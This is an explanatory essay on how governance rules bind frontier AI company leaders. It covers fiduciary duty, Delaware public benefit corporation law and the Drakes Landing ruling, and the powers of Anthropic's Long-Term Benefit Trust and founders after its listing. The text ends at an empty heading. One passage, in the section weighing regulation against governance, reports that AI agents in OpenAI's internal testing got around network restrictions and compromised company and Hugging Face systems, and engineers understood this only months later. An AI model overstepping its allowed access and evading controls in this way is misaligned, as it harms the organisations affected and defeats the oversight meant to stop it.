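# How governance and appointment rules can bind the leaders of AI companies to public safety

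## Why does it matter who appoints and removes the leaders of an AI company?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. Their leaders decide when to release a new model, when to hold one back for more testing and when to switch one off. If they judge badly, much of the harm falls on people who own no shares in the company and may never have used its products. Corporate governance is the set of rules, some in statute and some in the company's own documents, that determines who those leaders are, whose interests they must serve and who can overrule or dismiss them. It matters for safety because laws and contracts leave many of these decisions to whoever leads the company.

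### Who decides what in a company

Shareholders own the company, but their authority is mostly limited to electing its board of directors and voting on a few large matters such as mergers. The board legally directs the company, and it hires and dismisses the chief executive. The chief executive and the other executives (lawyers call them officers) run the business day to day. At an AI developer, this includes making most of the decisions about training, testing and release.

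The company law of the US state of Delaware governs both OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the default rules in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director, with or without a reason. But they cannot bypass the board and appoint the company's officers themselves. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015) describes a case in which the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, struck down an attempt to do so. Directors cannot remove one another either, a rule the same court restated in 2010, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*. Shareholders can therefore remove directors, the board can remove the chief executive, and the chief executive can remove almost everyone else.

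A company can change many of these rules in its charter, the founding document it files with the state. The charter can stagger the directors' terms, in which case shareholders can normally remove a director early only for cause. It can also create share classes, categories of shares with their own voting and economic rights, and let one class elect some of the directors. Only that class can then remove those directors without cause. The charter can also give some of the board's powers to a person outside the board. Provisions like these allow someone with almost no money in a company to choose the people who run it. Anthropic, which listed on the stock market in November 2026, has such an arrangement. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company can appoint and remove four of its seven directors, while the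 founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

Directors and executives also owe a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and those it serves. Lumen Learning, an online course provider, defines a fiduciary as a person who holds power for another's benefit. In an ordinary company, the ultimate beneficiaries are the shareholders. Courts enforce the duty lightly. Under the American business judgment rule, judges seldom second-guess a decision that directors made honestly and on reasonable information, so leaders usually have more to fear from whoever can dismiss them than from a judge.

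### Faithful to whom?

When one person (the principal) hires another (the agent) to make decisions, the agent has interests of their own and will not always do what is best for the principal. This is the principal-agent problem, and *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives the standard account of it. The principal can spend money on monitoring the agent, and the agent can spend money on "bonding", meaning guarantees of good behaviour. Even with both, the agent's decisions will fall somewhat short of what is best for the principal, and Jensen and Meckling call the cost of that shortfall the residual loss. The paper opens with Adam Smith's remark of 1776 that company directors, who manage other people's money, will not watch over it with the "same anxious vigilance" as partners watching their own.

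Share-based pay, independent directors and shareholder votes are all meant to address this problem by pushing executives to act as shareholders wish, but this does nothing for bystanders. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a bargain a negative externality. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, sees this as the core policy problem of frontier AI because training and deploying the systems creates risks, some of them catastrophic, that the developers do not bear.

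In principle, courts could make a company pay for the harm it causes, but only up to the value of its assets. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when the harm exceeds that value. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that for rich firms this matters only in large catastrophes, which are the accidents at issue here. A contributor to the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) gives three reasons why frontier developers underinvest in safety: the judgment-proof problem, the race between developers, and the slowness of regulation.

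Solving the principal-agent problem can make the externality worse. Armour and Gordon (2014), in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value*, cite several studies of banks in the 2008 financial crisis, which found that executives with the strongest incentives to raise the share price worked at the banks that took the greatest risks and suffered the greatest losses. This is a correlation from another industry, and AI developers do not fail in the way banks do, but it is a reason to doubt that a company run well for its shareholders is also safe.

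### Why rules leave the decision open

No contract or regulation can spell out the safe decision in advance for every situation. The economist Oliver Hart built a theory on this point. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) explains, a contract that cannot specify what the parties should do has to specify who decides when they disagree. Hart and two co-authors applied the idea to private prisons in 1997. They found that a prison's private owner typically has too strong an incentive to cut costs in ways that lower quality and that no contract can fully describe.

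Safety at an AI developer depends partly on judgment. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on catastrophic risk, bars deployment of a highly capable model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject it.

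Statutes have so far left much the same gap. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish frameworks describing how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks (Ramakrishnan, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*). OpenAI (2026) wrote and published a framework in May to meet that law and European rules. It keeps the internal practices that go beyond the legal requirements in its separate Preparedness Framework.

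### A release decision in numbers

In a hypothetical case, a company has a new model ready. Waiting for further safety work would cost the company $3 billion and cut the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost society $1 trillion, of which the company would bear $100 billion before running out of money.

| | Company | Society, including the company |
|---|---|---|
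| Loss if the accident happens | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| Expected loss avoided by waiting (1% of that) | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Cost of waiting | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Net result of waiting | −$2 billion | +$7 billion |

A leader who serves the shareholders releases the model, while one who serves the public waits, even though both are honest and competent and believe the same estimate of the risk. The table leaves out what users lose while they wait for a useful product. If that loss exceeded $7 billion, the leader who serves the public would release the model too.

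### Five levers

The outcome could depend on what duty leaders owe, who selects and removes them, who can veto a decision, how the company pays them, and what they personally risk.

A leader with a different duty would have to use a different column of the table. *Regulating Corporate Governance in the Public Interest* (2016), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, proposes a "public governance duty" for managers of firms whose failure would endanger the wider economy. A public benefit corporation comes closer to this than an ordinary company does, because its directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of others and a stated public benefit. A narrower approach is to count the damage to shareholders' other investments. Armour and Gordon point out that most shareholders own parts of many companies, so a disaster at one firm hurts the rest of their holdings.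 In the invented case, if $200 billion of the outside damage fell on other companies that the same shareholders owned, their expected saving from waiting would rise from $1 billion to $3 billion, and they would break even.

The power to select and remove leaders affects the person who weighs the numbers in the table, not the numbers themselves. A body that answers to the public can appoint a chief executive who would wait despite those numbers, or directors who would dismiss a chief executive who didn't wait. Different bodies can hold the powers of appointment and removal, and a formal right to remove a leader may be hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back four days later.

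A leader's own preference matters less when someone else can veto a release. Stokel-Walker reports that at OpenAI the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but a Safety and Security Committee in the controlling nonprofit can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. In the example, such a committee would stop the launch if it cared about the $10 billion and heard about the one percentage point, an estimate that would come from the company's staff. A veto can block a release, but it cannot make anyone do the safety work that the delay was for.

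To see how pay could affect the decision, suppose the chief executive owns 1% of the company. Their share of the $2 billion expected gain from releasing on time is $20 million, so a bonus of more than $20 million for completing the safety work would make that the better choice for them financially. The Swedish Academy's account describes a model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in which rewards for what is easy to measure draw effort away from everything else. This makes a safety bonus difficult to design, because revenue is much easier to measure than accidents that were prevented.

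Personal liability is a difficult way to deter executives from risking a rare accident. To outweigh the same $20 million, a fine payable only after the accident would have to exceed $2 billion, because waiting lowers the chance of paying it by just one percentage point. Few executives could pay that much, so they are judgment-proof too. A penalty for skipping a required safety review would need to exceed only $40 million if the chance of detection were even. For banks, Armour and Gordon favour an intermediate approach in which directors and officers would owe damages to their own firm when misconduct contributed to large losses, even if the firm had not gone bankrupt.

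These controls depend on one another. If shareholders appoint a committee with a veto and the committee owes its duty to them, it will compare $1 billion with $3 billion like everyone else.

### Would regulation or liability do better?

The main objection to using governance rules for public safety is that the state should instead regulate companies that harm outsiders or make them pay, and leave their managers to serve shareholders. Armour and Gordon say this is the usual view among scholars of corporate governance, and they accept that outside rules are clearly better where those rules solve the problem.

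Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages for near misses, so that liability might cover even disasters too large for anyone to compensate. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, and a jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that chance is $2 billion, so each participant receives a further $20 million in punitive damages. A developer that expected such judgments would have reason to delay deployment even if its board stayed the same. Weil concedes that courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and that the scheme fails if catastrophes arrive without smaller warnings. Ramakrishnan adds that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, even though society depends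 heavily on them to find those risks. He proposes regulation in advance, with government or neutral experts checking the developers' work, rather than changes to their boards.

Supporters of governance rules reply that outsiders learn of many important decisions late or never. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of choices, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. It also recounts that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and testing got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. Neither a regulator nor a board would have been likely to understand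 sooner, so the episode supports governance rules only where they also ensure that such information reaches people with the power to stop the agents.

Armour and Gordon give another reason not to rely on regulation alone. Managers who must maximise the share price may find it cheaper to lobby for weaker rules than to reduce the harm, so their duty to the company affects how well regulation works. They propose making directors and officers personally liable, both to complement prescriptive rules and to substitute for them, though they say they are far surer of the problem than of their solution.

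Competition limits what any of the levers can do at a single company. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each developer can slow itself but not the others. Suppose a rival in the invented case is about to release a similar model, so that waiting cuts the chance of an accident by only 0.2 percentage points. The expected benefit of waiting to society falls to $2 billion, which is less than the cost of the delay, so even the leader who serves the public releases the model. OpenAI has left room for this reasoning in its policy. Fortune (2025) reported that the company said in April 2025 it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

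## What does a public-benefit charter oblige a company's leaders to do?

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law, so their directors owe a different duty from the directors of an ordinary company. The difference matters most when someone offers to buy the company. It matters less when the board decides whether to release a model, because ordinary directors already have considerable freedom in that decision.

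### The ordinary duty

A Delaware court stated the ordinary duty with unusual clarity in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craigslist, a classified-advertising website, gave most of its service away, and the two men who controlled it wanted that to continue after their deaths. eBay owned 28.4% of the shares and had begun to compete with craigslist. The two men adopted a "poison pill", a plan that makes a takeover prohibitively expensive by diluting the buyer's shares, which they defended as protection for craigslist's public-service culture.

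The court rescinded the plan. It found that the real motive was to punish eBay for competing, and it also rejected the argument about culture. It held that directors who have accepted investors' money in a for-profit company must promote its value for those investors.

Under the same opinion, judges will not question directors' rational belief that charitable gifts, higher wages or a particular culture will eventually pay off for shareholders. An AI developer's board could similarly defend a delayed release by arguing that an accident would ruin the company's reputation. In the hypothetical release decision above, waiting cost shareholders $2 billion and left society $7 billion better off. Directors who waited would face serious legal trouble only if they admitted, as craigslist's did, that they weren't trying to make money for shareholders.

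### What the PBC statute says

Delaware first allowed companies to become PBCs in 2013. The rules are in sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. The changes described in Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) do not affect those sections.

A public-benefit corporation is still a for-profit company, but its charter must name at least one specific public benefit. The statute defines this as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. Preventing AI accidents would fit that definition, but each company chooses its own benefit, and an AI developer doesn't have to choose safety. Writing in The Conversation in February 2026, a scholar of nonprofit accountability points out that neither OpenAI Group's mission nor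 that of the nonprofit above it explicitly mentions safety, and argues that this will make it hard to hold their boards accountable for safety.

Section 365, the central provision, requires the board to run the company in a way that balances the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in the charter. The statute assigns no weights to these interests. In the hypothetical case, a board could give up the shareholders' $2 billion for the sake of everyone else, or it could put the shareholders first this time, and a judge could not determine from the text alone which decision balanced the interests properly.

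Section 365 then treats directors as having satisfied their duty, however they strike the balance, if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not by itself make a director "interested" in that decision. A director who stands to gain from an early release as a shareholder could therefore still vote on it and keep the protection.

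Whether directors ever pay damages also depends on the company's charter. Delaware lets a charter excuse directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, a failure to meet the balancing requirement by a director without a conflict of interest does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter says it does. A developer that wanted its directors to risk damages for such a failure could write that exception into its charter.

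The statute also requires the board to send shareholders a statement at least every two years. It must cover the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards the board has set to measure progress, the facts about that progress, and the board's own assessment of how well the company did. The board doesn't have to publish the statement or have anyone outside the company check it, though a charter can require both. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020) contrasts this with many other states, which at that time required outside evaluations and public annual reports.

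### An offer from the wrong buyer

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to show how directors' duties differ in a public-benefit corporation (PBC). In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, he imagines that Twitter's directors thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate. In his view, refusing Musk's offer would still have breached their duty to shareholders, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Had Twitter been a PBC, its directors could have weighed the effect on public debate against the price.

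In slightly simplified terms, an ordinary board can reject a bid it considers too low, and the craigslist opinion accepts poison pills for that purpose. Rejecting a generous bid because the buyer would be bad for the public is much harder to justify. Once the board has decided to sell control, *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware decision, requires directors to seek the best price they can reasonably get.

Suppose two buyers bid for an AI company. One offers $100 billion and will keep the safety staff, and the other offers $110 billion and will dismiss them. If both bids are in cash and equally certain to go through, the directors of an ordinary company must accept the $110 billion. The directors of a public-benefit corporation (PBC) may accept either bid.

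### The first court ruling

Delaware's Court of Chancery confirmed in July 2026 that the *Revlon* price rule does not bind the directors of a public benefit corporation. No earlier case law directly addressed these corporations, according to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*.

In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook (2026) ruled on the rescue of MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students. MPower's loan terms required it to hold $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025, and it was running short. Two investment funds that had already lent it nearly $109 million offered $20 million more if they could convert the old loans into shares. The final price was $2.25 a share, down from $15.50 in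 the last funding round in 2021, and the deal would raise the funds' stake in the company from about 25% to nearly 85%.

A committee of three independent directors hired its own advisers, looked for other offers and approved the deal. Holders of more than half the shares had objected and asked for a shareholder vote, but the company never held one. A group with nearly 30% of the shares sued.

Cook dismissed the case. He held that a duty to get the best price contradicts the statute's instruction to balance three interests. He then found that section 365 protected the committee. The shareholders had complained that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal, which concerns only one of the three interests. They later argued that it had not balanced the interests at all, since there was no record that it had. Cook replied that they had to allege facts showing this, and that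 they could have asked to inspect the company's books first. He read the "sound judgment" test as a ban on waste, which in Delaware means a deal in which the company gets nothing in return.

The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) concludes that PBC directors "can and must" balance the three interests. The ruling supports "can" much more strongly than "must". MPower's directors won without having to show that they had balanced anything, and no Delaware court had enforced the balancing duty against a PBC's board before then. But Cook left open a tougher test for sales of control, under which a judge might ask whether the directors' balance was reasonable.

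The ruling's clearest practical effect so far has been on paperwork. Akerman, another law firm, advises PBC boards to record in their minutes how they considered each of the three interests. A shareholder who later inspected an AI developer's minutes could then see whether the board had discussed the risks of a release at all. But the board could also use the minutes to justify a decision it had made for other reasons.

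### Who can go to court

People hurt in an AI accident can't sue under the PBC statute. Under Section 365, directors owe them no duty because of the harm or their interest in the public benefit. They can still bring an ordinary claim for damages against the company, within the limits described in the previous section.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the shares between them. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. Going public therefore makes a suit much easier to start. Plaintiffs suing a company worth $1 trillion would need $20 billion of shares if it were private, but only $2 million if it were listed. An advocacy group could buy that much, or a thousand people with $2,000 of shares each could sue together. They would still have to meet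 the usual conditions for suing on a company's behalf and overcome the protection that defeated MPower's shareholders.

Most shareholders have little reason to sue for more caution, because such a suit would often ask the court to make their own investment less profitable. The MPower plaintiffs, who had by far the best opportunity yet to test the balancing duty, sued over the price. Public officials also have some hold over OpenAI. Delaware News (2025) carries the state attorney general's statement that OpenAI committed to a structure that gives safety and security primacy. OpenAI made that commitment because of its history as a nonprofit, and a company that had always been an ordinary PBC would not have needed to make it.

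### Dropping the status

Shareholders can also vote to end the company's PBC status. This used to take two-thirds of the outstanding shares, but Sullivan & Cromwell (2020) report that Delaware cut the requirement to a simple majority in 2020. The board has to propose the change first, so directors who value the status can protect it for as long as they keep their seats. A charter can also require a larger majority.

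Musk's AI company, xAI, gave up a similar status in Nevada. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from the state's business portal, dates the company's formation to 9 March 2023. It was a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the form, and its stated purpose was to do significant good overall for society and the environment. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* adds that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report, and that both requirements are stricter than Delaware's.

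xAI gave up its status as a Nevada public-benefit corporation in May 2024, according to state filings described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. It had held the status for at most fourteen months. Musk was in litigation with OpenAI at the time, and MediaPost did not report the change until the following year. xAI's duties to commission an assessment and publish a report ended with the status, so Nevada's stricter rules could not bind the company once the people who controlled it wanted to give up the status.

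### How PBCs behave

It is hard to tell whether becoming a PBC changes what a company does. Delaware's benefit statements go to shareholders, so outsiders cannot readily count how many companies write them or compare their contents. Even if PBCs had a good record, the legal form might not be the reason, because companies that choose it may have been more public-spirited to begin with.

Few PBCs have publicly traded shares. La Nación lists the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, and says the publicly traded ones are all much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI, which could be worth trillions of dollars. Veeva is the most relevant to whether investors will tolerate the form, because it went public as a conventional company in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021, when it already had public shareholders. But a mistake at an eyewear company or an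 insurer doesn't threaten the public the way a failure of a frontier AI system might. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

Anthropic may disclose more under stock market rules than in its benefit statement. Gadinis expects investors to ask a listed company many questions and the company to want to answer them, and he thinks this could be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's corporate structure. That seems plausible for risks that could hurt the share price, but less so for harm that would fall mainly on outsiders, which the balancing duty is supposed to cover.

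### Is permission worth anything?

Critics usually object that a public-benefit charter permits directors to protect the public but doesn't require them to. The Conversation's contributor notes that the board decides how to weigh the interests and what to report about them. Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that people with a mission to benefit society might be expected to give way to investors, because the company keeps needing new money and business partners and its employees hold shares. The company also can't easily pay people to resist, because a benefit to society is much harder to define than a profit.

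Defenders of the form reply that permission is useful in itself. Rick Alexander, who runs the advocacy group The Shareholder Commons, proposed in 2022 that Musk turn Twitter into a PBC. "If you want a company to be more responsible, a PBC is an enabler," he told Kerber, a Reuters journalist. A PBC's chief executive cannot tell worried colleagues that the law forces the company to put profit first, and a director who wants to delay a release does not have to pretend that the delay will pay for itself. This advantage matters mostly in a sale of the company. It matters less in decisions about releases, because the ordinary duty already gave leaders little excuse for putting profit first. Courts would have accepted almost any honest explanation based on long-term value.

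The balancing duty may also fail to slow leaders who take it seriously. Kreps worries about a Silicon Valley "bubble" in which people sincerely believe what they are building is good for humanity. Directors who believe this can count an early release as a public benefit, and then two of the three interests count in favour of release. They would be balancing in good faith, so a court would have no reason to intervene.

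Fried and Reiter worry that people with a mission may do too much. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licence. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed, and in 2022, against the directors' wishes, it gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently.

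The PBC statute gives nobody that much independence. Shareholders who dislike how the directors strike the balance can elect different ones, so in an ordinary PBC the people who judge the balance are the same people who lose money when the company sacrifices profit. Anthropic's trust, which elects directors through a special share, is meant to give part of that judgment to someone else.

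## How much power does Anthropic's trust have over the company's leaders?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) has five trustees, none of whom has a financial stake in the company. It can choose and remove three of Anthropic's seven directors on its own, and it shares control of a fourth seat with a board committee that the founders will probably dominate. The Trust cannot itself block a release or dismiss the chief executive, but four directors can do either. In a serious dispute with the founders, the director in the shared seat would therefore have the deciding vote.

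### The 2023 design

When Anthropic explained the Trust in 2023, it pointed out that a public benefit corporation's directors may weigh the public's interests but are accountable only to shareholders. Anthropic argued that the lack of accountability to the public matters more the larger a company's effects on outsiders, and it thought the effects of AI might be larger than any before.

Anthropic's solution was to create "a different kind of stockholder". The Trust holds a special share class, Class T, with the right to elect and remove some of the directors but no right to the company's profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the arrangement, calls this class its foundation. The directors the Trust elects have the same legal duties as the others, but the people who choose them gain nothing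 when the share price rises.

The Trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries, and its purpose is the same as Anthropic's. The trustees must consider more than safety and see that the company balances the three interests that its directors have to weigh, including the shareholders'. Anthropic expected the trustees to make sure, for example, that leaders have reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market first. It did not expect them to intervene in everyday commercial decisions.

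The Trust's power was to grow in stages until it elected a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested design, and it thought a young company often works best when its leaders have few people to consult.

### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative became chair. The others were Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US, Jason Matheny of the policy research institute RAND, and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center. Christiano was the only one who worked mainly on the technical problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and he left in 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute.

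Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They can evidently serve several terms, because Shah was still chair in October 2026, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Anthropic has since announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported another appointment five days before the company published its prospectus.

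This method of selection protects the trustees from investors, but it also gives regulators, courts and the public no say in who is chosen. A trustee who wanted to confront the company would need the support of colleagues both to cast the Trust's single vote and to keep the post the following year.

The rule against holding a financial stake in Anthropic applies to the trustees but not to the directors they choose. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and one of the Trust's directors, held 9,410 Anthropic shares before the listing, according to Financial Express. They were worth about $780,000 at the offering price, too little to matter much to a billionaire. A charitable fund he set up also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares.

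### What the listing changed

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion. Before the sale, Anthropic reorganised its shares into five classes, because selling so many to the public could have let outside investors outvote the founders.

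The table combines descriptions of the prospectus from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Toyo Keizai's *アンソロピック､公益性重視で"独特なガバナンス"の全容*. "General matters" are shareholder proposals and the election of directors outside the Trust's class.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
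| E | Employees other than the founders | On limited matters only | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors, and generally has no other vote | No |

Each founder who remains a member of Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and the majority decides. Any four of the seven can therefore win every general vote, even if all the other shareholders oppose them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, whose recent listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, needs the votes of three other founders to direct the Class F share.

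Anthropic justified the arrangement in its filing by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They are also among its largest individual shareholders. Each kept roughly 240 million shares and options after the offering, worth around $20 billion at the offering price, although they have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. The founders may well care about safety as much as any trustee does, but unlike the trustees, they lose money when a release is delayed.

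### Three directors or four?

The listing also changed who fills the seven board seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), described the arrangement in early October, based on the charter then in force. Common shareholders elected two directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president. Investors with voting preferred shares elected one, Yasmin Razavi. The Trust elected the other four.

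The Trust elects only three directors by itself, according to an Associated Press article carried by La Nación. It nominates a fourth, but can seat or remove that person only if the board's nominating committee agrees. Many reports on the listing, including The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), still give the Trust four seats.

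These counts are compatible. According to the prospectus, as quoted by the Associated Press, the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. A majority of seven is four, and "generally" allows for an exception. Most likely, there are four Class T seats, three of which the Trust controls on its own. The exact terms of the exception matter a great deal, but so far the only source for them is one news agency's description.

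| Seats | Who chose the director before the listing | Who chooses the director now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Common shareholders | Shareholders, with 50.1% of the vote held by Founder LLC |
| 1 | Investors with preferred shares | Shareholders, with 50.1% of the vote held by Founder LLC |
| 3 | The Trust | The Trust |
| 1 | The Trust | The Trust, with the nominating committee's consent |

The founders can now choose who takes the seat that belonged to investors, and they can influence one of the Trust's four seats. Their influence over the Trust's seat may be less new than it looks, since loops points out that the Trust was already party to an unpublished voting agreement that could have restricted its choices.

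The founders' influence over the nominating committee comes from a Nasdaq exemption. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to select a company's board nominees, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. The Standard reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board, and that it is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The Trust's formal majority therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that limits that majority. Anthropic has not used the exemption elsewhere. Most of its directors are independent, as are all members of its audit and compensation committees.

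### Who would win a dispute?

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a model that the trustees believe is unsafe. The managers make such decisions and the trustees have no vote on them, so the release goes ahead by default. The trustees can try to persuade the directors they elected and can replace three of them, but the board would need four of its seven votes to order a halt.

The Trust itself cannot remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, as an Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in 2023. But the directors it elects can vote to dismiss the chief executive, which would take four board votes.

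The next table shows how the board would vote if each director followed the wishes of the people who chose them and Dario Amodei voted on his own dismissal. Directors might vote differently, since the law expects them to use their own judgment.

| The director in the shared seat | Motion to halt a release | Motion to dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with the Trust | Passes 4–3 | Passes 4–3 |
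| Sides with the founders | Fails 3–4 | Fails 3–4 |
| Has left, and the seat is vacant | Fails 3–3 | Fails 3–3 |

A tied motion fails, so a vacancy favours the founders. The nominating committee could prolong the vacancy by rejecting the Trust's nominees. The charter that loops examined also let the chief executive break ties on the board, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the listed company kept that rule, he could also use his tie-breaking vote during a vacancy to pass proposals that need the board's approval. A vacancy might help the Trust only in a vote on his own dismissal. If Amodei stayed out of that meeting because of his conflict of interest, the Trust's three directors would outnumber the other two.

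Once someone fills the shared seat, neither side acting alone can remove them. This could make the seventh director the most independent member of the board, but only if the committee first consents to an independent person.

If the board dismissed Amodei as chief executive, the founders could not easily reverse the decision. Their Class F share has no vote on the Trust's directors, and reinstating him would also take four board votes. He would, however, keep his seat as a director and his vote in Founder LLC.

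A lack of time and information may limit the Trust more than the number of votes does. Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with the directors "will have to go through the effort of removing directors" and may be unable to remove a majority. A model could be on sale before they finished. The Trust is entitled to advance notice of some actions, but the examples loops gives, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the sale of a majority of the shares, don't cover an ordinary release.

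Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a more powerful Trust that can stop company decisions. If the Trust had a direct veto, the calculation above would not apply. But the Associated Press and NDTV Profit both say the Trust exercises its power by choosing directors, as Anthropic did in its own 2023 description, so the board would probably have to be the one to stop a decision.

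### Can the founders overrule the Trust?

Shareholders may be able to override the trustees if enough of them agree. Anthropic said in 2023 that most changes to the Trust would require the agreement of the trustees and of either the board or the other shareholders. But it also included "failsafe" provisions that let a sufficiently large majority of shareholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the Trust gains seats. Anthropic explained that few people get such a design right at the first attempt, so someone had to be able to fix it.

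The charter does not include a power to override the trustees, according to loops. It allows the Class T share to convert into an ordinary one only if the Trust consents. The override power must therefore be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October 2026.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his summary of the prospectus, that the founders can overrule the Trust "with the employees". This fits what Anthropic said about the failsafe provisions. It would also explain why the company created Class E, which gives employees a vote on limited matters but no money.

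How many more votes the founders would need for an override depends on the required majority. After the offering, Founder LLC has 50.1% of the vote and each of the seven founders has another 1.6% through their own Class A shares, for a total of 61.3%. If an override took two-thirds of the general vote, they would need another 5.4 percentage points, which employees might supply. If it took 85%, they would need almost 24 points and probably the support of large outside investors. These thresholds are illustrations, and the rules could count each class separately. Mowshowitz's reading is plausible, but the public descriptions of the structure are not enough to confirm it.

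Employees would be an uncertain check on the founders. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that OpenAI's staff, who held valuable shares, joined the campaign that brought Sam Altman back in 2023. Anthropic's employees also own shares, and they would lose money if the Trust delayed a profitable release. Some may value the Trust more than the money, but no vote has tested this.

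### After the founders

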